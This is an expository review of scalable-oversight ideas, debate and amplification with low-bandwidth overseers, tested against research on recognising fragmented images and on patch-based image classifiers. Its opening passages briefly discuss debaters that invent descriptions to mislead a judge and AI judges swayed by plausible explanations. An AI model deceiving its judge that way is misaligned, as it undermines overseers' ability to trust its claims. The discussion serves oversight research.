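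We can't learn much about liars from this, because every debater was defending an answer it had chosen itself. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a made-up description could mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues had already explained why the judge needs some evidence that cannot be faked. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed. Without the one pixel, Bob could make up a dog, and the judge could check only whether his story was consistent.

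Adhikari and Lapata suggest that future work give the judge a partial view of the image. This would help only if the judge used the view, and machine judges often make poor use of images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image barely affected their performance, because they tended to favour the more informative answer whether or not the image supported it. In one example, a model judging two answers failed to account for the fact that the image didn't reveal a person's name, although it identified this when asked the question directly.

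*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a larger effect of removing the image. Nearly every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when given a blank picture instead. These judges evidently used the picture, though a plausible explanation could still mislead them. People may be better judges than these models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found what its title says, which is a reason not to dismiss the one-pixel game on the basis of machine judges' behaviour.

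### From "cat" to pixels and back up

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), quotes a comment in which Paul Christiano describes playing three rounds of a similar game. A debater says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears. She supports this by saying that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The debaters keep moving to simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano thought an honest debater would have little trouble winning, and he took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images too.

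In amplification, workers can go through the same tree of claims in the opposite direction, from the bottom up. At the bottom, each worker looks at a few pixels and reports whether there is an edge. Workers one level up use these reports to decide whether two edges meet at about 60 degrees. Further up, a worker combines two such corners with the fur between them and reports an ear. The worker at the top receives reports of two pointed ears, slit pupils and a small nose, and answers "cat". None of them has seen more than a few pixels or a few short reports.

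Debate and amplification use the tree differently, though. Irving and colleagues compare a debate to one path through the tree of all possible arguments. The full reason for an answer is the entire tree, but a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the rest, much as one game of Go between experts is evidence about which opening move was better. Irving and colleagues prove that in an idealised debate between perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

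Amplification has no opponents to pick out the disputed path. If every claim rests on ten simpler ones and the tree is five levels deep, a debate goes through five steps, while workers starting from the bottom have 100,000 claims to evaluate. Alice can see the ear and draw a box around it, but a group that has never seen the photograph must consider every place an ear could be. In a picture of a million pixels, a triangle with ten possible sizes and 36 possible orientations could appear in 360 million ways.

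In amplification, training is meant to remove most of this work. Once a model has learned to recognise edges, an overseer can use it to answer questions about corners, and so on up the tree, so nobody has to go through all of it.

Even so, the game supports a weaker conclusion than Christiano's. A debater's win shows that someone who has already recognised the cat can justify that answer in small steps. Workers who have never seen the picture also need to know which steps to take.

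### How little a low-bandwidth overseer sees

Saunders converted Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs into pixels and words. An overseer within that range can see 6 to 24 grey pixels or read 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Saunders estimates that she could read 10 to 38 words of typical English. Christiano's claim about the left ear is 19 words long, so it may be too long for her to read safely. But she can pass material to other copies of herself without looking at it.

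Saunders points out that if a person can receive only a finite set of inputs, someone could record her response to each one and use the resulting lookup table in her place. At 30 seconds per entry and 40 hours a week, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take one person about 400 years, or a few hundred people a year or two. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups could recognise a cat should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

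A person looking at six grey pixels can't use what she knows about cats. Saunders concluded that such a system wouldn't really learn from humans how to reason. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. This made him more nervous about Christiano's approach, though he remained somewhat optimistic that further work would clarify whether it could succeed.

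### Look-alike faces and "human transistors"

Wei Dai, who had supplied the translation example, replied to Saunders that the tree works only for categories whose differences people can explicitly understand. He asked readers to imagine photographs of two people who look alike. Someone who knows both can reliably tell them apart by subtle differences in their features or geometry, but may be unable to say what those differences are. An honest debater in this position knows the answer but has no simpler claim to support it, so the tree has nothing below its top claim.

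Christiano's response to the translation example was that the group can use outside sources to make up for lost abilities, and it applies here too. For the two faces, the outside source could be a set of labelled photographs. Workers could measure hundreds of distances in each one, find which distances differ between the two people, and add up the evidence about who is in a new photograph. This might work, but the group would be doing machine learning by hand.

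Wei Dai made a similar complaint in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He thought people's understanding of corrigibility, by which he roughly meant being helpful to users and keeping them in control, might be as hard to break into parts as their knowledge of French. He saw no clear advantage over using machine learning directly if the system has to learn corrigibility from outside. Learning from other people also brings back the original dilemma, since large inputs might corrupt the people who answer and small ones leave out much of what they know.

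In the discussion that followed, he asked whether overseers who can't use their natural abilities are just "human transistors", carrying out the mechanical steps of an algorithm. If somebody can write that algorithm, why not run it on a computer?

Christiano gave two reasons. People with small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code can. More importantly, the algorithm might work but be far too slow, and amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. The search through 360 million possible ears, for example, would benefit from this. Wei Dai replied that a program could then replace the overseer, and that another way of approximating the algorithm might suit it better. Christiano agreed that any method that could compete with deep reinforcement learning would do, but he knew of no other candidate. He put the chance of this scenario at about 50 per cent, assuming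 that amplification works at all.

His answer explains why people might want to amplify an algorithm they already have, but not where they would get one for telling two similar faces apart.

### A neural network worked out by hand

For many images, training has already produced such an algorithm. A neural network multiplies numbers, adds up the results and passes them on, and people could do each of these steps without seeing the picture. In a small network for recognising digits, 784 pixels feed into 30 artificial neurons, which feed into 10 outputs, one for each digit. That takes 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 multiplications. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 66 hours, ignoring the additions. Thirty people, each handling one neuron, could finish the first layer in a little over two hours, and the second would take about five minutes.

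A classifier for photographs may need four billion multiplications, which would take one person about 1,300 years without a break. A hundred workers would need almost 13 years. A million could finish in about 11 hours if nobody had to wait for anyone else's result.

Each input is just two four-digit numbers. These can form 10⁸ different pairs, which is the number of inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe about. So workers who see only tiny fragments can together recognise a cat, even if none of them has ever seen one, and they will be as accurate as the network apart from rounding errors.

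The workers are also human transistors. If someone altered the network's weights so that it called every cat a dog, they would multiply as before and notice nothing. The knowledge of cats is in the weights, which came from training on whole photographs. The exercise shows that recognition can be split into tiny steps, but the workers doing those steps cannot supervise the result.

Workers could do more if they understood what the network's parts meant. A worker who knew that a neuron was supposed to respond to pointed ears could look at a patch of the photograph and check whether the neuron had responded correctly. The network would then resemble Christiano's tree of claims, with branches produced by training.

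In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features found by sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into more interpretable parts. This suggests that researchers can trace a language model's computations through its neurons without first translating them into such features.

That doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a meaning a worker could use, and image classifiers may differ from language models. Meaningful neurons would also bring back the problem of fragment size, because a worker checking a neuron for pointed ears has to see a patch big enough to contain an ear, which is far more than 24 pixels. And if a neuron responded to only one of Wei Dai's two look-alikes, the best description of it might be that it responds to faces like hers.

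## How well people recognise images they see in pieces

Christiano's tree of claims depends on whether people can recognise a cat from small reports about edges and ears. Philosophers and psychologists were already arguing in 1890 about whether a whole is anything more than its parts. Psychologists have since tested people on pictures that were shuffled, cropped or visible only through a small window. Most of the fragments in these experiments are much larger than the few pixels that a low-bandwidth overseer sees, so people can use their ordinary eyesight.

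### One note per listener

In *On 'Gestalt Qualities'* (1890), the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels imagined dividing a melody among several listeners so that each hears a single note. Someone who hears the whole melody has all the notes in mind by the end, and he asked whether she has anything more in mind than the separate listeners do together. He asked the same about a shape when each person sees only one part of it. He thought there was something extra in both cases and called it a Gestalt quality, from the German word for shape or form.

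Von Ehrenfels didn't expect introspection to convince anyone who disagreed, so he argued from similarity. If someone plays the first line of the folk song "Muss i denn" in C major and then in F sharp major, the two versions share no notes, yet anyone slightly musical hears the same tune. If she then plays the original notes in a different order but the same rhythm, hardly anyone will notice a resemblance. This would make no sense if a melody were just the sum of its notes. He also considered the reply that a melody consists of the intervals between notes. He answered that the same intervals in another order make another melody, and that anyone who insists on the right order has accepted Gestalt qualities under a different name.

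In the same year, the American psychologist William James imagined telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. James was attacking the theory that small units of feeling add up to a larger one by themselves. He held that things combine only through their effect on something else, as muscle fibres pull together only because they are attached to the same tendon.

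Both arguments are about experience. Whether a group can get the right answer is a separate question, which we can test. The twelve men could number their words and hand them to a thirteenth, who would read the sentence. James's account allows for this man, since he is the "something else" that the words affect. If the question is only whether the sentence mentions a cat, the man with the word "cat" can answer without anyone reading the whole sentence.

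Suppose a coordinator has to recognise a transposed tune that may start on any of the twelve notes of the octave with equal probability. Each listener is then equally likely to hear any note, whatever the tune, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sum of the logarithms over all the listeners is also 0, so the coordinator learns nothing if they report only how strongly their own notes favour the tune. If they report the note itself and its place in the order, the coordinator can calculate the intervals and name the tune.

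### Shuffled photographs

The experiment in Devi Parikh's *Recognizing Jumbled Images* (2011) is close to the story of the 100 squares. People can often tell what a photograph shows even when it is cut into blocks and shuffled. Parikh wanted to know whether they do this by mentally reassembling the picture or just by using clues from individual blocks.

The photographs came from three collections, with 50 pictures per category. The outdoor scenes included coasts, forests, highways and streets, and the indoor scenes included kitchens, gyms and staircases. The objects were aeroplanes, cars from behind, faces, motorbikes, watches and ketches (a kind of sailing boat). Ten people recruited online looked at each picture for as long as they liked and chose its category from a list, earning half a cent per answer.

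Parikh first varied the number of blocks. Accuracy on the outdoor scenes dropped significantly once the grid was finer than 12 by 12. The longer side of each picture was 256 pixels, so each block of a square picture had about 450 pixels in a 12 by 12 grid. The finest grid was 64 by 64, which leaves 16 pixels per block, about as many as a low-bandwidth overseer could look at. Accuracy was drastically lower with that grid, although people could see all the blocks together. Indoor scenes needed larger blocks, and Parikh used a 6 by 6 grid for them.

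To save money, Parikh kept a random 36 of the 144 blocks from each outdoor scene and object. Accuracy did not fall significantly when black gaps marked the missing blocks. When the 36 blocks were pushed together into a smaller grid, accuracy was higher than with all 144, perhaps because each block then appeared larger on the screen. Parikh took this as a sign that people weren't reassembling the picture, since losing three-quarters of the blocks would have made that harder.

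In all three collections, people did much better than chance on the jumbled pictures but significantly worse than on the intact ones. Objects were easier to recognise than scenes, whether jumbled or intact. Parikh expects people to need larger blocks when the categories are more alike. People might tell a forest from a sunset with tiny blocks but would need large ones to tell one make of car from another.

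In the final test, people labelled blocks one at a time without seeing the rest of the picture, as the 100 workers would. Parikh used only pictures that all ten people had classified correctly when intact. The jumbled version also had to produce a clear favourite among the answers, right or wrong, with at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. This left 160 pictures:

| | Outdoor scenes | Indoor scenes | Objects |
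|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Grid | 12 × 12 | 6 × 6 | 12 × 12 |
| Blocks used per picture | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Pictures kept | 43 | 70 | 47 |
| Favourite answer right when jumbled | 35 | 55 | 42 |

Ten people labelled every block, giving 57,600 answers at half a cent each, or $288 in total. They were right more often than chance but far less often than people who saw a whole jumbled picture. Blocks from the object pictures were the hardest, because many of these pictures have plain backgrounds and a blank block gives no clue.

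Parikh then combined the answers by a weighted vote. For each block, a category scored the share of the block's ten viewers who had chosen it, and the category with the highest total across blocks won. The result agreed with people's answers to the jumbled pictures about as often as those people agreed with each other. It also predicted their mistakes on the 28 pictures where the most common answer was wrong. Using only the answer from the block on which viewers agreed most worked much less well.

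A person who sees all 36 shuffled blocks at once seems to do little better than isolated workers whose votes are counted. Neither has the arrangement of the blocks, which probably explains most of the difference from an intact picture. The vote doesn't use the blocks' original positions, and Parikh didn't test whether workers who reported those positions could do as well as people who see the intact picture.

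The agreement may be weaker for other pictures, because this selection left out any that people found ambiguous. It was also based on ten viewers per block, or 360 answers per picture, and a vote among 36 workers with one answer each would be noisier. Voting can also give too little weight to decisive evidence. Suppose that on each of 35 blocks three people out of ten say "mountain" and two say "coast", while the last block shows a ship's mast and all ten say "coast". Adding the vote shares from each block gives mountain the win by 10.5 to 8. Adding log likelihood ratios could avoid this mistake, because a ship's mast is so improbable in the mountains that one block could outweigh the other 35.

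Parikh also wrote a simple program that matched each block's colours and textures to one of 500 typical blocks, then voted in the same way. On the full collections of outdoor scenes and objects, it classified jumbled pictures about as accurately as people did. People were much better than the programs of the time at classifying intact pictures, and Parikh concluded that the programs' main weakness was in using the arrangement of the blocks.

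Voting requires little of the coordinator, but an earlier experiment suggests people do badly when they have to find a pattern in numerical messages themselves. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010), Parikh and Zitnick reduced each photograph to a list of numbers describing its colours or edges, and displayed the list as an abstract coloured pattern. People learned from labelled examples which patterns went with which category. They were consistently less accurate than the best standard learning program given the same numbers, and they stopped improving after 4 to 16 examples.

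Both people and programs did much better on difficult pictures when the list recorded things like whether the object was furry or had a head. A coordinator would therefore probably prefer descriptions to measurements. But people had supplied these descriptions after looking at the object, and a worker who sees only one square of fur can't tell whether the animal has a head.

### The smallest recognisable patch

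Most of Parikh's blocks were too small for people to identify reliably on their own. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest patches that people can identify without seeing the rest of the picture. They cropped photographs or reduced their resolution in small steps until more than half of the viewers failed to identify the object.

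Recognition fell abruptly. The share of viewers who answered correctly dropped by 71 percentage points on average between the smallest patch that people could recognise and the next step down, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). Ullman and colleagues concluded that every feature left in that smallest patch is essential.

This is a problem for a fixed grid, which may cut through the patch that matters. Suppose the smallest recognisable patch is 15 by 15 pixels and each worker sees a square of 30 by 30. If the patch is equally likely to be anywhere relative to the grid, it lies entirely within one square only 28 per cent of the time. If the squares overlapped by half in both directions, at least one would always contain the whole patch, but this would require about four times as many workers.

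A patch that most people can't name may still contain useful evidence. Suppose 20 per cent of people say "cat" when shown a fragment of a cat, and only 1 per cent say it when shown a fragment of something else. One worker's answer of "cat" then has a likelihood ratio of 20.

Ullman and colleagues also tested computer models on the same patches. The models' accuracy fell by only 14 points, and the researchers inferred that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked. The comparison is flawed because they had chosen these patches where people failed at the next step, and there was no reason for a model to fail at the same place. *Five points to check* reports that the difference disappears when a model is tested on patches selected by its own failures.

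The same problem affects a large video study, *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 36 short first-person clips of kitchen actions, such as opening, pouring or washing something. More than 4,000 people took part. Each saw only one crop of any clip and typed up to three words to describe the action. When at least half recognised a crop, the researchers cut it into four smaller, overlapping crops and tested those on other people. They repeated this until none of the smaller crops passed.

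Human accuracy fell by between 31 and 43 points, depending on the action, from the last recognisable crop to the smaller ones. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers compared crops in which at least half of people recognised the action with crops in which fewer than half did. But a drop that large means that many of the smaller crops were well below the one-half threshold. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues found that people relied on a few details, especially a hand touching an object.

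They also tested a video model, and the change in its confidence in the right action ranged from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall. This suggests the model was using more of the background. However, confidence is a different measure from the share of people who answer correctly, and the crops again came from cases where people had failed.

The same study includes a test much like von Ehrenfels's rearranged tune. The researchers cut each of the smallest recognisable clips into five time segments and shuffled them. Recognition fell below half for 345 of 474 clips. This count may overstate the effect of shuffling, since many of the clips were probably already close to the threshold. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues report that people coped well with shuffling when the decisive detail was still visible.

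### A window that moves

A person who examines a picture through a small hole sees many fragments of it, one at a time. In 1991 the psychologists Jack Loomis, Roberta Klatzky and Susan Lederman compared this kind of viewing with touch. People felt raised line drawings of common objects with one or two fingertips. In the visual version, they used a pen to move a drawing behind a window on a screen. The window showed about as much of the drawing as one or two fingertips would cover.

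With the one-finger window, people recognised the drawings about as often and as quickly by sight as by touch. The difficulty of recognising the drawings by touch evidently came from the narrow field of view. Doubling the width of the window helped people considerably by sight, but adding a second finger hardly helped by touch, perhaps because people are poor at combining what they feel with two fingertips.

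Unlike separate workers, the person at the window remembers what she has already seen and knows roughly how far she has moved since. She can also follow a line that leaves the window on the right. Von Ehrenfels pointed out that hearing a melody also depends on memory, since otherwise all tunes ending on the same note would leave the same impression.

A group of workers would have to put all this into their messages. One worker would report that a line leaves her fragment halfway up the right-hand side, and the coordinator would look for a neighbour whose line begins at the same height. This matters more for line drawings than for Parikh's photographs, because a short curve could belong to almost anything, while the colour and texture of a block can suggest a forest. But written notes don't fade as memories do, and 100 workers can look at the same time. A coordinator with good notes might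 therefore do better than one person at the window, but the 1991 experiment didn't test this.

### Faces

Faces are the images that people are most likely to need configural information to recognise. According to *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational" in the Face Perception Literature* (2012), researchers generally agree that people recognise most objects by their parts. We also describe objects this way, as when we say that a dog has pointy ears. Faces seem to be different. Many psychologists think that people automatically combine the features of a face and perceive it as a whole, which they call holistic processing.

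One of the main pieces of evidence is the composite-face effect. Researchers join the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. People then have to ignore the bottom half and say whether the top half matches one they saw just before. This is harder when the halves line up than when one is shifted to the side, because the aligned halves look like a new person.

The effect is moderate. In *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) tested 202 young adults, who were right 74.2 per cent of the time with aligned halves and 81.0 per cent with misaligned ones. In a smaller experiment in *Looking at the upper facial half enlarges the range of holistic face processing* (2023), the figures were 84.0 and 91.3 per cent, and the effect was significant only when people judged the top half.

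Seeing the whole face makes this task harder. A worker who saw only the top half couldn't be distracted by the bottom half and would probably do better than someone who saw both. The effect is good evidence that people find it hard to mentally separate a face into parts. A group of separate workers would fail if the whole face contained information that its parts lack, but the effect doesn't show that it does.

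Psychologists also disagree about what the effect measures. In the usual version, the bottom halves always differ, and researchers count only the trials in which the top halves match. If misalignment made people more willing to answer "same", it would produce the effect without changing what they perceive. The 2023 experiment is open to this objection. A fuller version adds trials in which the bottom halves match, so researchers can separate what people perceive from how they prefer to answer.

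Researchers who favour the fuller version often define holistic processing as a failure of selective attention, meaning that people can't ignore the irrelevant half. This definition doesn't require an illusion of a new face. *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* (2021) gives this view some support, because the effect was just as strong when the two halves fitted together badly. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* (2024) uses the same definition and separates the way the irrelevant half can help when it points to the right answer from the way it can hurt when it points to the wrong one.

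Leong and colleagues found no relationship between people's susceptibility to the composite effect and their memory for faces. Face memory did correlate with two other measures of holistic processing, the part-whole effect and the drop in performance when faces are upside down. A statistical analysis grouped these two measures with face memory but not with the composite effect. Leong and colleagues concluded that no single holistic mechanism is responsible for recognising faces.

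The part-whole effect is more relevant to separate workers. After learning a face, people are better at picking out its nose, for example, when they choose between two complete faces that differ only in the nose than when they choose between two noses on their own. This suggests that a worker who knows someone's face will be worse at recognising her nose alone than within the whole face.

Training might remove this disadvantage. Leong and colleagues mention an experiment by Leder and Carbon in which people learned isolated features instead of whole faces. They later recognised the features better in isolation than in a complete face. Workers who practise on fragments might therefore do better than the usual part-whole results suggest.

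None of these tasks directly compares a whole face with the best possible combination of its parts. Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012), in *The Perception of a Face Is No More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, made that comparison. They measured the lowest contrast at which people could recognise a face, and then did the same for each eye, the nose and the mouth alone. Sensitivity $S$ is one divided by this contrast, so a person who needs less contrast is more sensitive. Their index was

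$$\Phi=\frac{S_{\text{whole}}^2}{S_{\text{left eye}}^2+S_{\text{right eye}}^2+S_{\text{nose}}^2+S_{\text{mouth}}^2}$$

The index uses squares because, when the noise in different features is independent, the average log likelihood ratio from each feature grows with the square of its contrast. An index of 1 means people do exactly as well with the whole face as they would by adding up the evidence from the four features, and a higher index would mean they do better. For example, if each feature alone requires a contrast of 4 per cent, the complete face should require 2 per cent when the index is 1.

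The index was not significantly different from 1. The Association for Psychological Science's press release *In Recognizing Faces, the Whole is Not Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* wrongly said that people recognised a whole face no better than each feature alone. In the example, the complete face is visible at half the contrast a single feature needs. The experiment suggests that four workers with one feature each could match a person who sees all four, provided that they reported the strength of their evidence and somebody added it up correctly.

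Other experiments by Gold and colleagues gave mixed results on how well people do this adding. Gold, Tjan and Shotts (2009), in *Integration of Facial Information is Sub-Optimal*, found that people combined features less well than an ideal observer would. Gold, Barker and colleagues (2014), in *The perception of a familiar face is no more than the sum …*, tested whether familiarity makes people start using the relationships between features, and again found that people recognised the whole face no better than the sum of its parts would predict.

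Shen and Palmeri (2014), in *The perception of a face can be greater than the sum of its parts*, found a limit to the 2012 result. They repeated the procedure with faces that all had the same layout and got a similar index, but when the distances between features varied as much as they do among real people, the index rose above 1.

We should expect an index above 1 if the spacing between features helps to identify a person, since adding up the evidence from separate features leaves spacing out. A computer that used all the available information would also do better with the whole face, so an index above 1 doesn't require a special human way of seeing. When the layouts were identical, spacing provided no useful information. Wei Dai's two look-alikes might differ mainly in spacing, and then workers who only judged whether an eye or a nose looked familiar would fail.

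The workers could still report where the features are. If one gives the position of the left pupil and another gives the position of the right, the coordinator can subtract to get the distance between them. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) suggests that people may do something similar. Second-order features are the distances between the parts of a face. They have long been a standard example of what holistic processing is supposed to capture, but the study concludes that people process them analytically, as separate pieces of information. The workers' measurements would have to be precise, though. If the distance between the eyes differs by only a pixel from one face to another, two workers who are each off by a pixel can hide the difference.

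## Programs that classify photographs and tissue slides patch by patch

Parikh found that people who each saw one block of a photograph could often name the scene by a weighted vote. A program might do the same with smaller blocks and weights learned from many examples. Some researchers built such programs so that they could trace each answer back to particular parts of a picture. Others had to work this way because microscope slides of tissue are far too large for an ordinary network to process in one piece.

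### Averaging the scores of small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an image classifier that ignores where things are in the picture. They called it BagNet, after older methods that treat a document as a bag of words, counting the words but ignoring their order. BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Many layers of ResNet-50 combine each position with its neighbours, so the top layers respond to most of the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these operations with ones that use a single position. In the three versions they trained, each score depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

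BagNet turns each patch $x_i$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, written $\phi(x_i)$. It multiplies this list by a set of learned weights $w_c$ to get the patch's score for class $c$. It then averages each class's scores over all $n$ patches and converts the averages into probabilities:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_c\cdot\phi(x_i),\qquad P(c)=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{s_{c'}}}$$

The average is the sum divided by a constant, so this is the additive rule from the introduction with learned scores in place of log likelihood ratios. BagNet's patches overlap and are not independent, so adding their true log likelihood ratios would count evidence from the same lawn many times. Learned scores can partly correct for this, because training adjusts them until their average gives good answers, whether or not each score is right on its own.

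Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks received each photograph as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2 per cent of it. With patches of this size, the right class was among BagNet's first five choices for 87.6 per cent of photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012. VGG-16, a stronger conventional network, reached 90.1 per cent. The best bag-of-features programs from before deep learning scored up to 75 per cent.

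Counting only the first choice is a harder test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that BagNet's first choice is right 41.4, 55.1 and 61.3 per cent of the time for the three patch sizes. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. Still, even the smallest patch has 81 colour pixels, several times as many as a low-bandwidth overseer could look at.

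The messages can be simpler than those in the formula. Brendel and Bethge replaced every score from the 33-pixel version with a one if it was above a threshold and a zero if it was below. At some thresholds, accuracy on the five-choice measure stayed within 3 to 4 per cent of the original. A worker could therefore answer only yes or no for each class, and the total would be nearly as good. This is surprising, since weak evidence usually gets lost when workers can't report small numbers. It probably works here because there are many patches and the threshold was well chosen.

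Adding the patch scores also makes the answer easy to trace, because each patch contributes a definite amount to the total. Brendel and Bethge looked up the patches that contributed most to each class. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up. BagNet also mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber at the top of the picture, and a miniskirt with lettering for a book jacket. A worker holding the patch of fingers would be right to score it highly for "tench", since it is real statistical evidence, but a supervisor who saw that patch might reasonably question its relevance to identifying a fish.

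### Whether ordinary networks add up patches too

BagNet's design forces it to add up the evidence from each patch. Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks, which can use the whole picture, had learned to do something similar.

Researchers first rearranged the contents of photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which produces a new image with the same local patterns in different places. The accuracy of the VGG-16 network fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the new images very hard to recognise. But the algorithm matches statistics of a network's internal activity, so it preserves the kind of information such a network uses, which is not necessarily what people use. The algorithm also didn't work for ResNet and DenseNet, two newer families of network, and at the time nobody fully understood why.

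Their other main test was more direct. If a network adds up evidence, hiding two distant parts of a picture should lower its score by the sum of what each does alone. Suppose hiding the cat's ears lowers the score for "cat" by 2 and hiding its paws lowers it by 1. Hiding both should then lower it by 3. Writing $\ell(x)$ for the score of picture $x$ and $\delta_i$ for the change that hides part $i$, the condition is

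$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

In BagNet, hiding several parts of a picture at once changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes from hiding each part alone, provided the parts are more than a patch's width apart. Because the effects add, five loose wheels score higher for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, which has only two. Brendel and Bethge tested other networks by hiding a regular pattern of squares covering about a quarter of the picture, both all at once and one by one, and comparing the combined change with the sum of the separate changes. For VGG-16, the two were close when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. The deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between parts.

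All the networks relied on much the same patches as BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet scored highest, about 13 per cent of the picture, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. Hiding the squares chosen by the best of four methods with access to ResNet-50 itself lowered that probability only to 0.38. This doesn't prove that ResNet-50 adds patches up, since a network could combine the same patches in a more complicated way.

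Brendel and Bethge concluded that ImageNet doesn't force networks to learn how the parts of an object fit together, because local features are enough to do well on it. Their results support this strongly for BagNet and VGG-16 but less strongly for the deeper networks.

### Texture, local shape and shuffled squares

Around the same time, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape about 95 per cent of the time, according to Doshi and colleagues, while ResNet-50 and similar networks typically chose the texture 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Many researchers concluded that networks are biased towards texture, and some tried to correct the bias by training networks on repainted photographs.

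In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the experiment was unfair. The "elephant skin" often included bits of outline as well as texture, and it filled more of the picture because it covered the background as well as the cat. People also gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much of its usual accuracy each network kept.

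Burgert and colleagues found that an older-style ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture in photographs. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape but leaves large parts intact. With a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide, it kept only 28 per cent. They inferred that the network relied mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes earlier tests in which Baker and colleagues drew a similar distinction. The networks in those tests could use local contours but seemed to have no access to an object's overall shape.

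Isolated workers need squares that still hold enough information when nobody knows their places. That information can be the texture of fur or the curve of an ear, because one worker can see either. Twenty people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second kept 76 per cent of their accuracy on the shuffled 6 by 6 grid, and two networks with more modern training kept 62 and 65 per cent. So the squares held much more information than the older ResNet-50 used. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which could easily cause errors in a network that relies on local shapes.

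The repainted photographs did not teach networks much about overall shape. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained on them preferred shape more strongly than one trained on ordinary photographs, but responded to shuffling in much the same way. This makes sense if the training mainly weakened its reliance on texture. Newer kinds of network seem less dependent on texture to begin with. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent models it tested used shape to tell an object from its background, and that randomising the textures made no difference for several.

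### The same sixteen pieces in two arrangements

The cleanest test of configural information would keep every piece of a picture and change only the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues made such a test from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant.

They made the pieces with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the model worked out how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, then combined the two changes. The final test had 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit only if it identifies both pictures in a pair, which random guessing would achieve about 1.2 per cent of the time.

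A program that only adds up scores for the 16 pieces must give both pictures the same answer, so it can never get both right. BagNet does slightly better because some of its patches cross the joins between pieces.

| Network | Pairs with both animals right (per cent) |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
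| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 77.8 |

The best networks came close to people's scores. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how many anagrams a network solves. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have almost the same first-choice accuracy on ImageNet (76.4 and 75.0 per cent), but SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams. The pictures' shared black-paint style was probably not the main problem for low-scoring networks, since Doshi and colleagues report that even these could often recognise a single picture from a pair. A larger set of 1,440 pairs produced nearly the same ranking of the 86 networks they tested.

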